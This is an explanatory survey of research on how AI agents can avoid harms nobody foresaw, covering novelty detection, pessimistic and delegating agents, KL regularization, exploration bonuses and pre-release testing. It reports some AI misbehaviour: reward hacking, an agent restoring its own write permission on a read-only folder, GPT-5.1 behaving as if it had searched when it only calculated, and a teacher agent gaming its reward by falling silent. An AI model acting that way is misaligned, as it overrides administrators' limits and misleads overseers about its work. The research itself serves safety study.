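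Harms that nobody knows about yet are the hardest for an agent to learn, because people's choices reflect the same ignorance as the agent's. A robot that entered a house in the 1950s and found asbestos round the pipes could reasonably have inferred that the owners wanted it there, and they would probably have confirmed this if asked. Their expected future reward would also have left out any illness from asbestos, because they didn't know it could cause one.

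An agent that knows exactly what people mind can still fail to predict what its actions will do. If the agent in September 2026 had asked for permission to delete the old mirror, the developer would presumably have agreed, since the task was to rebuild it. The script would still have followed the junctions.

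## Can an agent recognise what is new to it and hold back?

An agent that can't predict what an action will do may still recognise that the action is unlike anything it has tried. It could then choose something more familiar or ask a person. This caution could in principle help even with harms that neither the designer nor the agent foresaw. But the agent needs a reliable way to detect novelty and a sensible rule for responding to it. *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (2026) notes that SAIL-ON, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, formally separated detecting novelty from characterising it and adapting to it.

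### Signs of novelty

One sign that an action is new to an agent is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. Training brings their estimates closer together for familiar actions, but they can still differ on unfamiliar ones. Suppose five networks value a familiar action at 6.8, 6.9, 7.0, 7.1 and 7.2, and a novel one at 3, 5, 8, 12 and 12. The novel action has a higher average (8, compared with 7) but also a much larger standard deviation (about 4.1, compared with 0.16). An agent that subtracts one standard deviation from each average rates the novel action at 3.9 and the familiar one at 6.8, so it chooses the familiar one.

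A density estimate instead measures how probable an input is, given what the agent has seen before, and treats improbable inputs as new. This can fail badly when an input has many parts. Suppose each of the 1,000 lights on a control panel is on 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The most probable single pattern has every light on, and is about 10^70 times as probable as any particular pattern with 600 lights on. But so many patterns have roughly 600 lights on that the agent will practically always see one of those, and practically never the fully lit panel. A detector based only on low probability would rate the fully lit panel as the most familiar pattern.

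An agent with a world-model can also compare its predictions with what actually happens. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* describes a method that reports novelty when one rule in the world-model fails several times in a row, but someone has to choose how many failures are enough. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2023) avoids setting a threshold by hand. Its world-model predicts the current state from the history alone, then revises the prediction after receiving the current image. A large revision means the image was unexpected. The detector raises an alarm if the revision exceeds a threshold, which it calculates from how much the history and the image each contribute to the prediction at that moment.

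The researchers trained agents in Atari games, simulated robot tasks and a small grid world, then changed something in them, for example by making the cars invisible in a road-crossing game. They compared their detector with an older one that uses an ensemble of five networks. When nothing had changed, the older detector's false alarm rate averaged 27.5 per cent on the robot tasks and 30.8 per cent on the Atari games. The new detector's rate was 1 per cent or less, and it detected the switch to invisible cars almost at once. The older detector was faster on some robot tasks, but its false alarm rate on one of these reached 68 per cent.

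Both detectors compare a prediction with an outcome, so they can raise an alarm only after the agent has acted. That may be soon enough to stop a robot before its next step, but it is too late if the last step was irreversible. An agent can measure disagreement between value estimates before it acts, so that measure is more useful for preventing damage.

### Confident errors and hidden differences

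A network can be very confident about something it has never seen. Suppose a simple classifier learns to tell hares from zebras by height, and gives a 1.3-metre animal a 92 per cent probability of being a zebra and a 0.3-metre animal 8 per cent. If the odds keep rising with height at the same rate, the classifier will be over 99.999 per cent sure that a 3.3-metre elephant is a zebra. The elephant is far from the training data, but the classifier becomes more confident because it has to divide all its probability between the two animals it knows.

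*Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) presents a more realistic test, Novel-SS, which uses photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. They show new species, new behaviours, new combinations of familiar species or behaviours, and new light or weather. A system has to recognise the kind of novelty because a new species needs a new category, while a change in the light does not. A baseline system built from existing methods had some success but left "substantial room for improvement".

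Ensembles don't solve the problem if their members make the same mistake. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives less weight to rewards when an ensemble's value estimates disagree or when human ratings vary. In grid worlds with simulated raters, the method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6 per cent. It assumes that errors in the reward tend to grow with the measured uncertainty. That is reasonable when the networks have seen too little data, but five networks trained on the same unrepresentative data can all give the same wrong answer.

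Novelty is also hard to detect when a new situation looks familiar. Zollicoffer and colleagues changed the damping of a simulated four-legged robot, which affects how it moves but not what it looks like. They measured how often a detector gave a step from the changed robot a higher novelty score than a step from the unchanged one, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. Their detector scored about 51 per cent, and the older one did no better.

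The junctions in the September 2026 deletion were a hidden difference of this kind, because deleting what looks like an ordinary folder is one of the most familiar operations on a computer. If someone had asked five copies of the agent what the script would delete, they would probably all have said the old mirror.

A detector can also react to the wrong thing. In one grid world, Zollicoffer and colleagues disabled the goal, but their detector mostly reacted when the agent saw the back of a door. The door had been there throughout training, but the agent had learned an efficient route and never looked back at it. After they trained an agent from both sides of the door, the detector's accuracy rose from 49 to 91 per cent. An agent that has become very good at one way of doing a task may therefore find many harmless things new.

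### Language-model agents in changed surroundings

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested how language-model agents respond when an assumption they rely on stops being true. The researchers used a language model to study successful attempts at computer tasks, identify an assumption behind each, and change the system so that the assumption failed. For example, a folder the agent expected to write to might become read-only. The task remained possible, but nobody told the agent about the change.

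On one set of 140 tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1 to 53.4 per cent. Even the success rate of GPT-5.5, which did best on the original tasks, fell from 97.0 to 74.5 per cent. When the researchers described the change in the instructions, the models recovered 72 per cent of the lost performance on average, so most of the difficulty was in working out what had changed.

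The weaker models often noticed that something was wrong. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 both recognised the change in about 80 per cent of attempts. But GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 55.3 per cent for Grok, and revised its strategy in 77.5 per cent, compared with 47.1 per cent. The models that adapted poorly were more likely to repeat an approach that had already failed.

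Training in changed surroundings helps an agent cope with them. Ordinary training with GRPO raised a small model's success on the changed tasks from 7.1 to 11.1 per cent. When half the training tasks contained a change, success rose to between 27.6 and 29.5 per cent, depending on whether the model also saw the unchanged versions of those tasks.

These tests reward an agent for getting past a surprise, not for holding back. Singh and colleagues mention that an agent could deal with the read-only folder by restoring its own write permission. That is harmless in a test, but on a real system an administrator may have made the folder read-only to protect its contents. The researchers acknowledge that an agent can complete its task through harmful actions, and suggest future tests of whether agents respect limits on access.

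### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that holds back because of how it chooses actions, without a separate novelty detector. The agent starts with a large collection of world-models, weights each by its probability of being the true one, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after every observation.

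To choose an action, the agent ranks its world-models from most to least probable and selects them in that order until their combined probability exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. For each possible policy, it finds the lowest expected reward that any selected model predicts. It then follows the policy for which this lowest reward is highest.

Suppose an agent has three world-models with weights of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. A novel action is worth 1 in the most probable model, 0.6 in the next and 0 in the least probable, where it causes a disaster. A familiar action is worth 0.7 in all three. The novel action is worth 0.90 × 1 + 0.07 × 0.6 + 0.03 × 0 = 0.942 on average, so an ordinary agent would choose it. The pessimistic agent's choice depends on β.

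| β | Weights of the models considered | Worst case for the novel action | Worst case for the familiar action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.7 | Novel |
| 0.95 | 0.90 and 0.07 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Familiar |
| 0.98 | All three | 0 | 0.7 | Familiar |

With β at 0.95, the agent avoids the disaster without considering the model that predicts it, because the novel action already looks worse than the familiar one in the second model. This is partly luck, since if the novel action were worth 0.8 in the second model, the agent would choose it unless β were at least 0.97.

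Pessimism doesn't help if none of the agent's models predicts the harm. Suppose the novel action is worth 1, 0.9 and 0.8 in the three models but would really cause a disaster. Its worst case is at least 0.8 for any β, so the agent always prefers it to the familiar action. Cohen and Hutter address this by giving the agent so many world-models that some predict disaster after almost any new event.

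### Being the first to cause an event

If the agent's collection of world-models includes the true one, it also includes a pessimistic twin of that model for any event that has never happened, such as someone cutting a particular cable. The twin makes the same predictions as the true model until the event happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. It needn't contain any explanation of why cutting the cable would be so bad.

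Until the event happens, each observation changes the weights of the twin and the true model by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays constant. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the models the agent considers, so any action that would cause the event has a worst case of zero. The agent chooses another action if one has a worst case above zero. If none does, it hands the decision to a mentor, which may be a person or a policy the designer already trusts.

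From this, Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent will probably never be the first to cause the event. The probability is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w

where w is the twin's weight at the start. The formula allows for the chance that misleading observations make the agent doubt the true model for a while, which would also lower the twin's weight.

If w is one in a million, a 99 per cent guarantee requires 1 − β to be at most 0.01 × 0.000001, so β must be at least 0.99999999. The agent needs less pessimism if it first watches the mentor long enough to become more confident in the true model. If this raises w to one in 10,000, a β of 0.999999 is enough.

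The guarantee covers harms that neither the designer nor the agent has thought of, including those that people would not recognise until much later. None of the impact penalties or methods of learning from people comes with a comparable proof. But the proof depends on strong assumptions:

- The collection of world-models has to include the true one, and its pessimistic twin for the event in question.
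- A program has to be able to work out, within limits on time and memory, whether an action would cause the event.
- The true rewards must always stay above some positive minimum, so that the agent's fear of getting zero reward for ever never comes true.
- The event must be new. The theorem offers no protection against a harm that has already happened once, or one that the mentor causes.

Like AIXI, this agent cannot run on any computer unless its collection of world-models is very simple. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep some of the benefits. But the smaller collection in an approximation might leave out the relevant twin, and the agent would then have no reason to avoid that event.

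### When the agent defers to its mentor

The agent also defers to the mentor when the mentor might do much better. At each step, it picks a world-model and a model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, if its worst-case value is 0.7, the mentor would earn 0.9, and the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the agent defers 10 per cent of the time.

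Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while the chance that it defers to the mentor falls towards zero. They can't give a limit on how long this takes.

The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin at each step, earning 1 point for heads and half a point for tails. The pessimistic agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however high β is. Both results have happened many times before, so the agent can choose heads more often without risking anything new.

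### Traps and delegation

An agent with no advice or prior knowledge can't learn safely in every environment. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two environments and two actions. In the first environment, one action earns a point at every step, and the other leads to a trap, a state where the agent earns nothing forever. In the second, the effects are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can find out only by risking the trap.

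Kosoy's agent avoids this by delegating to an advisor. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour. For a while, it acts as though one of them were true, but checks each action before taking it. If the advisor would never take that action according to any hypothesis the agent still considers plausible, the agent delegates the decision, watches what the advisor does and updates its beliefs.

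The advisor must never enter a trap, and must have at least a small chance of choosing the best action in every state. As long as the advisor meets these two conditions, most of its choices can be poor. If all the actions are safe, even someone who acts at random can be the advisor, because the agent can work out which of the advisor's actions are worth copying.

Kosoy proves limits on the agent's total regret and on the number of times it delegates. If the agent plans 16 times as far ahead, the limit on total regret grows about eightfold, so the limit on average regret per step roughly halves. The limit on delegations about doubles. But the proof requires finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and one of the hypotheses has to be true. Even a finite set can be far too large to use, such as the set of every possible arrangement of files on a disk.

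### Asking for help in states the agent has never seen

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) replace the list of hypotheses with an assumption they call local generalization. If a mentor has said that an action is safe in one situation, it is probably safe in a very similar one.

They measure the total chance of a catastrophe, because a low average chance per step can still add up to a high total. An agent with a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe at each step has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one.

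Local generalization is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, then in the worst case an agent that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always have avoided it. If the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn, both the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help can approach zero.

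A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends this result to agents that also have to earn reward. The agent first works out what an ordinary learning algorithm would do. It then looks for the most similar situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action. If that situation is close enough, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor again. The agent's average performance provably approaches the mentor's, even if it never sees the same state twice and some mistakes are permanent.

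Over T steps, the number of requests in the proof grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and the limit on extra risk shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Both rates depend heavily on n, the dimension of the state space, which is how many numbers the agent needs to describe a situation. The table shows what these formulas imply without constants and logarithmic factors.

| Dimension | Requests in a million steps | Increase in T needed to halve the limit on risk |
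|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 32,000 | 16 times |
| 10 | About 530,000 | About 4 million times |
| 100 | About 930,000 | Over 10^60 times |

An agent might do much better than these limits in practice. But a hundred numbers is very few for describing the state of a computer, and even with so few, the limits allow the agent to ask about almost everything.

The agent also needs a sensible measure of similarity. Two X-rays showing spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres usually indicate a similar risk of cancer. If the risk rose sharply above 3 millimetres, the agent would have to treat the two as different, although they look nearly the same. The researchers argue that recognising unfamiliar situations is easier than constructing a full description of this kind, but still "far from trivial". If an agent's measure of similarity ignored whether a folder was a junction, the 614 junctions would look like folders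 it already had permission to delete, so it wouldn't ask before deleting them.

### Staying close to what people do

A designer can also use quantilization to make the agent behave much as a trusted person would. The agent ranks the actions the person might choose by score, keeps the top 10 per cent by probability, and picks one of them at random in proportion to how likely the person was to choose it. The agent is therefore at most ten times as likely as the person to choose any given action. If the person would do harm once in 10,000 decisions, the agent will do it at most once in 1,000, even if the harmful action scores highest.

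The percentage of top-scoring actions the agent keeps sets the balance between performance and safety. If it keeps the best 1 per cent, it finds better actions but may do harm once in 100 decisions. If it keeps only the best 0.01 per cent and the harmful actions have the highest scores, it will do harm every time.

Developers of language models more often use a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe this as standard in the leading language models of the time. Training starts from a base model that has learned to imitate human text, and the penalty grows as the agent's policy π departs from the base policy b:

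KL(π‖b) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / b(a))

If the base model would take an action once in a thousand times, an agent that always takes it receives a penalty of log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. The penalty is infinite if the agent has any chance of taking an action that the base model would never take.

This would be strong protection if the base model were the trusted person, but it only imitates them. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't predict what the person would do, so it must give some probability to things the person would never do. Suppose the person never takes a certain action, but the base model gives it a 1 per cent chance. The base model is still a close imitation by the usual measure. An agent that also takes the action 1 per cent of the time receives no penalty, although its divergence from the person is infinite.

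Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result for an ideal Bayesian imitator. After any event that is new and simple to describe, the agent can switch to a policy that earns almost the maximum reward, and the KL divergence from the imitator that this adds depends mainly on how complicated the reward and the event are. The imitator still gives some probability to people switching to that policy too, because it has no data on what they do after such an event. More training data helps very little, since new simple events keep occurring.

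Another experiment used a language model, Mixtral, in a simulated conversation between a teacher and a student. The agent wrote the teacher's lines and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half a point. With a KL budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing either. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies. Once both sides had fallen silent, the base model also assigned high probability to silence, so continuing it added almost no divergence.

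With a budget of 10 nats, the agent moved towards silence less reliably. The researchers calculate that this budget roughly corresponds to behaviour the base model would show once in 22,000 conversations, and they doubt that real teachers fall silent even that often. Another language model compared conversations and rated the base model's teacher better than the 20-nat agent's 89 per cent of the time.

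This is one experiment with a fairly weak model and a crude reward, and the theorem concerns an imitator that nobody can build. The experiment also didn't test every step of the theory, because the simplicity of the silence didn't result from earning high reward. But it shows how an agent can use up its budget early to reach a simple pattern that the base model will then continue. A quantilizer that used an imitation of a person would have the same weakness, since its guarantee would limit harm only relative to what the imitation might do.

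### An imitator that leaves gaps

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic base model. It uses several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose one model predicts that the person would choose action A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent, while another predicts 60 and 40 per cent. The pessimistic imitator gives A 60 per cent and B 10 per cent, and requests help the remaining 30 per cent of the time.

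If the true model of the person is among those considered, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A KL limit relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as one relative to the person. The imitator gives zero probability to any action the person would never take, so an agent with a finite KL budget can't take it.

The researchers couldn't test this with a language model, because nobody has a practical way to build such an imitator. An ensemble might approximate one, but the researchers are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities. The guarantee is also limited to actions that the person would never take, so if a competent developer might have written the same deletion script in September, even a perfect imitator would have allowed it.

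### What caution gives up

Most new actions are not disasters, and some work better than familiar ones. In the example with three world-models, an agent with β at 0.95 takes the familiar action and earns 0.7, although the novel one has a 90 per cent chance of earning 1. If the most probable world-model is correct, the agent gives up 300 points over 1,000 decisions. Its caution is worthwhile if the disaster is permanent and serious enough, but not if the agent could try the novel action once and go back to the familiar one.

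The pessimistic agent would refuse even a safe test. Suppose a test reveals which world-model is true but takes 0.05 points off the agent's score. If the agent runs the test and then chooses the better action, it earns 0.95 in the most probable model and 0.65 in the others. The average is 0.92, well above the 0.7 it earns from the familiar action. But the agent considers only the worst case, which is 0.65, so it keeps to the familiar action. Cohen and Hutter therefore give their agent a mentor to do the exploring. They also cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

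They argue informally that a less pessimistic agent could still achieve a lot. An agent with β = 0.99 should be willing to use any pattern that it is more than 99 per cent sure is real, and people probably overlook many such patterns. The agent could make improvements based on strong evidence, but it would try fewer ideas that are unlikely to work. Cohen and colleagues similarly expect that an agent regularised to their pessimistic imitator could be "decently superhuman" but would not reach its full potential.

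A limit on how far an agent may depart from human behaviour can restrict discoveries as much as mistakes. Suppose a model of human Go players had given AlphaGo's Move 37 a probability of one in 10,000. Playing it with certainty would be a departure of 9.2 nats, close to the 10-nat limit under which the simulated teacher went part of the way to silence. A limit loose enough to allow the move would therefore also have allowed much of that silence.

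Designers can reduce this drawback by applying caution to what an agent does rather than what it considers. Mario Krenn's program could search freely because it only produced designs. An agent that writes a deletion script could leave the script for someone to inspect, or first run it on a disposable copy of the files. The inspector would still have to notice the junctions, and the copy would have to include them.

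## Can exploration and testing find side effects before they do damage?

An agent can try actions in a disposable copy of the files, a simulator or its own world-model, where mistakes do little harm. If a side effect appears there first, people can deal with it before it does damage. Reinforcement learning already has methods for steering agents towards unfamiliar situations, although researchers designed them to find reward rather than harm.

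### Bonuses for novelty

An agent that acts at random will seldom find a reward that takes hundreds of correct steps to reach. Researchers therefore add an exploration bonus to the task reward, so that the agent also earns something for reaching unfamiliar states. A simple bonus depends on a visit count:

bonus = β / √N(s, a)

Here N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and β sets the size of the bonus. After 100 visits, the bonus is a tenth of what it was after one.

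Counting doesn't work when the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate. Their density model gives a game screen a probability ρ, learns from that screen, and then gives it a new probability ρ′. The pseudo-count is

ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If seeing the screen once more raises its probability from 2 to 3 per cent, the screen is still fairly new, and the pseudo-count is about 2. A rise to only 2.01 per cent gives a pseudo-count of about 196. With this bonus, an agent explored 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which most earlier agents had scored almost nothing.

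Another kind of bonus equals the agent's error in predicting what it will see next. The agent can keep earning this bonus by watching a television that shows random pictures, because it can never learn to predict them. This weakness is called the "noisy TV" problem. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put such a television in a maze and found that it drastically slowed learning.

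*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by changing what the agent has to predict. Each observation is fed to a neural network with fixed random weights, and a second network is trained to predict the first one's output. The second network makes larger errors on observations unlike those it was trained on, and these errors are the exploration bonus. Because the first network always gives the same output for the same input, chance events don't make its output unpredictable.

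In Montezuma's Revenge, this agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. An agent with an ordinary prediction bonus scored 400. It kept moving back and forth between two rooms because the game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so the agent could not predict which room it would end up in.

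### Why novelty is a poor guide to harm

These bonuses depend on what the agent observes, and none of them measures harm. Suppose the designer of the box-carrying robot adds a penalty of 2.5 points for each broken vase. The straight route is then worth 3.5 points and the detour 4, so the robot takes the detour. Now add a novelty bonus of 1/√n points for the nth broken vase the robot sees. The straight route is worth 4.5 points the first time, 4.2 the second and 4.1 the third, so the robot breaks three vases before the straight route is no longer worth more than the detour.

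Burda and colleagues similarly found that once their agent had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept playing with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. They suggest that such moments remain rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach. To keep the agent from becoming too cautious, they had let it count bonuses it might earn after losing the game. This is sensible only when the agent can start again after a loss.

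An agent may earn no exploration bonus for finding a harm that looks ordinary. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out that a bonus for new-looking states could fail to reward the discovery of new dynamics if the states look familiar. The junctions in the September 2026 deletion fit this description, since they looked like folders but behaved differently.

Exploration can teach an agent about the side effects of its actions. For example, an agent that has broken vases in a simulator can learn to predict that they break. The designer learns about these side effects only if somebody looks at what the agent broke.

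### Trying everything eventually leads to disaster

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows how dangerous unlimited exploration can be. It studies agents that are guaranteed to eventually do as well as possible from wherever they are, in any environment a computer could simulate. Under one assumption about the real environment, it proves that any event will either happen or become inaccessible to such an agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. The result also applies to side effects, such as the loss of someone's files.

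The proof shows that the agent has to try everything again and again. Suppose it has pressed a button ten times without benefit. In some possible environment, everything so far would look the same, but the eleventh press would bring the highest possible reward for ever. The guarantee covers that environment too, so the agent has to press the button again. The same argument applies after the eleventh press, and to any other course of action. If each press has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster, the agent has about a 0.005 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 presses without one.

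The result assumes that no agent can keep earning close to the maximum reward forever in the real environment, because an agent that had found a way to do so could stop exploring. A slightly weaker version also holds for agents that are optimal only on average over time.

The theorem shows that designers should not aim for this kind of optimality where disasters are possible. It doesn't mean that today's agents will destroy themselves, because no practical agent is guaranteed to be optimal in this sense. Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable for an agent to stop exploring once the likely gain no longer justifies the risk, as AIXI may do. Their own agent leaves exploration to a mentor. Another option is to have the agent explore somewhere a disaster would do no damage.

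### Asking people about imagined behaviour

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, have the agent explore inside a learned world-model and ask a person about what it finds. Their method, ReQueST, trains the world-model on recordings of random behaviour or safe demonstrations. It then uses the model to create four kinds of imagined behaviour:

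- Behaviour on which several reward models disagree.
- Behaviour with a very high predicted reward, which may reveal reward hacking.
- Behaviour with a very low predicted reward, which adds examples of danger.
- Behaviour unlike anything the person has already judged.

The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. The reward models learn from these labels, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied. The agent acts in the real environment only after that.

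*Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) reports a test in which an agent trained in a corner near its goal and then had to start from the opposite corner, close to a trap. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state without visiting any. Its agent never entered the trap, but it reached its goal in only about 60 to 80 per cent of attempts. Agents that asked for labels only on places they had visited never learned about the trap, and failed 75 per cent of the time. In these experiments, a program that always gave the correct label stood in for the human.

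A designer can choose how closely the imagined behaviour must follow the world-model. In the trap test, the researchers had to loosen this requirement to ask people about places the agent would not have reached in training. In a car-racing game, following the model strictly worked best. Loosening the requirement can reveal more surprises, but people may find the resulting scenes hard to interpret.

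*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. The agent had to collect three apples on a platform without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the platform to provide data for the world-model, and judging imagined behaviour took another ten hours. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training with an ordinary model-free method, and contractors' mistakes caused all of the ReQueST falls. The model-free agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on, but it then collected all three apples, while the ReQueST agent averaged two.

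The researchers also removed every recording of a fall and repeated the training, so the agent's world-model had no examples of falls. The agent was about as safe as before. People could recognise that the edge was dangerous and gave low scores for going near it.

This worked because a visible warning came before the harm. Rahtz and colleagues give the contrasting example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where there is almost no stage between the cup being safe and being broken. They also assume people can recognise unsafe situations, but doubt this will hold for future systems that tamper with their rewards in subtle ways.

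ReQueST can therefore show designers harms they forgot to list, as long as the imagined behaviour includes some sign of them. It would probably have missed the September deletion, which the agent seems not to have predicted.

### Simulated tools and replayed conversations

Language-model agents act through tools such as email, payment services and command lines. A developer can test them safely by having another language model simulate the tools. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes ToolEmu, which tests agents this way on 144 tasks. The agent chooses a tool and its input, an "emulator" model makes up the result, and an "evaluator" model scores the run for safety and helpfulness.

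Simulating tools with a language model saves developers from building or maintaining real ones for each test. *CM2* (2026) calls this the dominant approach to training agents to use tools. *HAICOSYSTEM* also simulates the people an agent deals with, to find risks such as a smart-home agent letting strangers in.

An emulator may miss the same effects as the agent. If it had simulated the September script, it might well have reported that the old mirror was gone, because it had no real disk where the junctions led anywhere. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which generates test scenarios automatically, acknowledges that its simulations cannot fully reproduce ambiguous surroundings or unreliable tools. It recommends moving some scenarios to test versions of real applications, and later to monitored real work in which a person approves risky actions.

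Another approach is to test a new model on real conversations before releasing it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between users and OpenAI's existing models, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They then looked for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimated how common the known kinds would be after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

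When the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92 per cent of cases. Tests built from prompts that had previously provoked misbehaviour were right in 54 per cent. For GPT-5.4, however, the method's estimated rates were no more accurate overall than assuming the rates had not changed since the previous model.

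The search for new kinds of misbehaviour is more relevant to unknown unknowns. The researchers knew of only one significant new kind in these releases, which they call calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Their automated audit found this behaviour in a simulated release, so they could have discovered it before the real one. They regard this as limited evidence because it concerns only one, relatively common behaviour.

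Their largest error was also in predicting this behaviour. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the difference seems to have come from mismatches between the test system and the real one.

Coding agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and services outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues gave their tool simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool use and read-only access to network services. Another model, asked to pick the real run from a pair, chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Without these additions, it chose the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time. However, a realistic run can still leave out an important side effect.

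### Searching for rare failures

Random testing finds rare failures slowly. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* describes a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand so well that it fell only once in about 110,000 attempts. A tester would need over 300,000 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fall, more than the humanoid had needed for training.

The researchers found falls much faster by training a network on falls from earlier versions of the robot, which fell more often. The network learned to predict which starting positions were dangerous. The researchers then generated many starting positions, tested the one the network predicted was most dangerous, and repeated this until the robot fell. The table shows the median number of attempts needed to find a failure.

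| Task | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid standing | 110,000 | 33 |
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 |

A guided search makes failures look more common than they are, so the researchers corrected for this when estimating the true rate. If the search picks a certain starting position 100 times as often as it would normally occur, each failure from that position counts as a hundredth of a failure. To estimate the humanoid's rate of falling to within a factor of three, with 95 per cent confidence, they needed 15,000 attempts instead of 510,000.

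The search depends on earlier versions failing in similar ways and on a definition of failure, such as the robot's head dropping below a certain height or the car hitting a wall. It can find unforeseen circumstances that lead to harm, but only if someone thought to include that kind of harm in the definition. If the humanoid stood up by leaning on a cat, the search would count that as a success.

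A tester who can't define the harm can look for varied behavior instead, as in Lehman and colleagues' diversify-and-filter approach or the search that found the humanoid travelling on its hips. For example, the tester could group a coding agent's runs by how many files changed outside the project and how many programs stopped working, then inspect one run from each group. A person might then review a hundred very different runs rather than ten thousand similar ones.

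The results depend on how the tester chooses behaviours to examine, and variety is not always informative. In Leike and Reddy's car-racing example, the imagined behaviour chosen for its novelty was a car standing still.

### What clean tests show

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 test runs without doing harm. If its true rate of harm is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent, so testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than that. At that rate, about 30 in every 10,000 runs would still cause harm. The 95 per cent upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of clean runs.

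| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the rate of harm | Harmful runs allowed per million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | About 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | About 3 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. But the bound falls slowly, which is a serious problem when a single failure could do great harm. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers want no more than one crash in 100 million miles. By this calculation, they would need about 300 million miles without a crash to be 95 per cent confident that the car meets that limit. Even a million simulated conversations would have less than a 10 per cent chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million.

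When tests reveal side effects, the number of kinds seen only once can help estimate the chance that the next run will show a new kind. If each run shows at most one side effect, and 12 kinds appeared exactly once in 1,000 runs, the Good–Turing estimate of that chance is 12/1,000, or 1.2 per cent.

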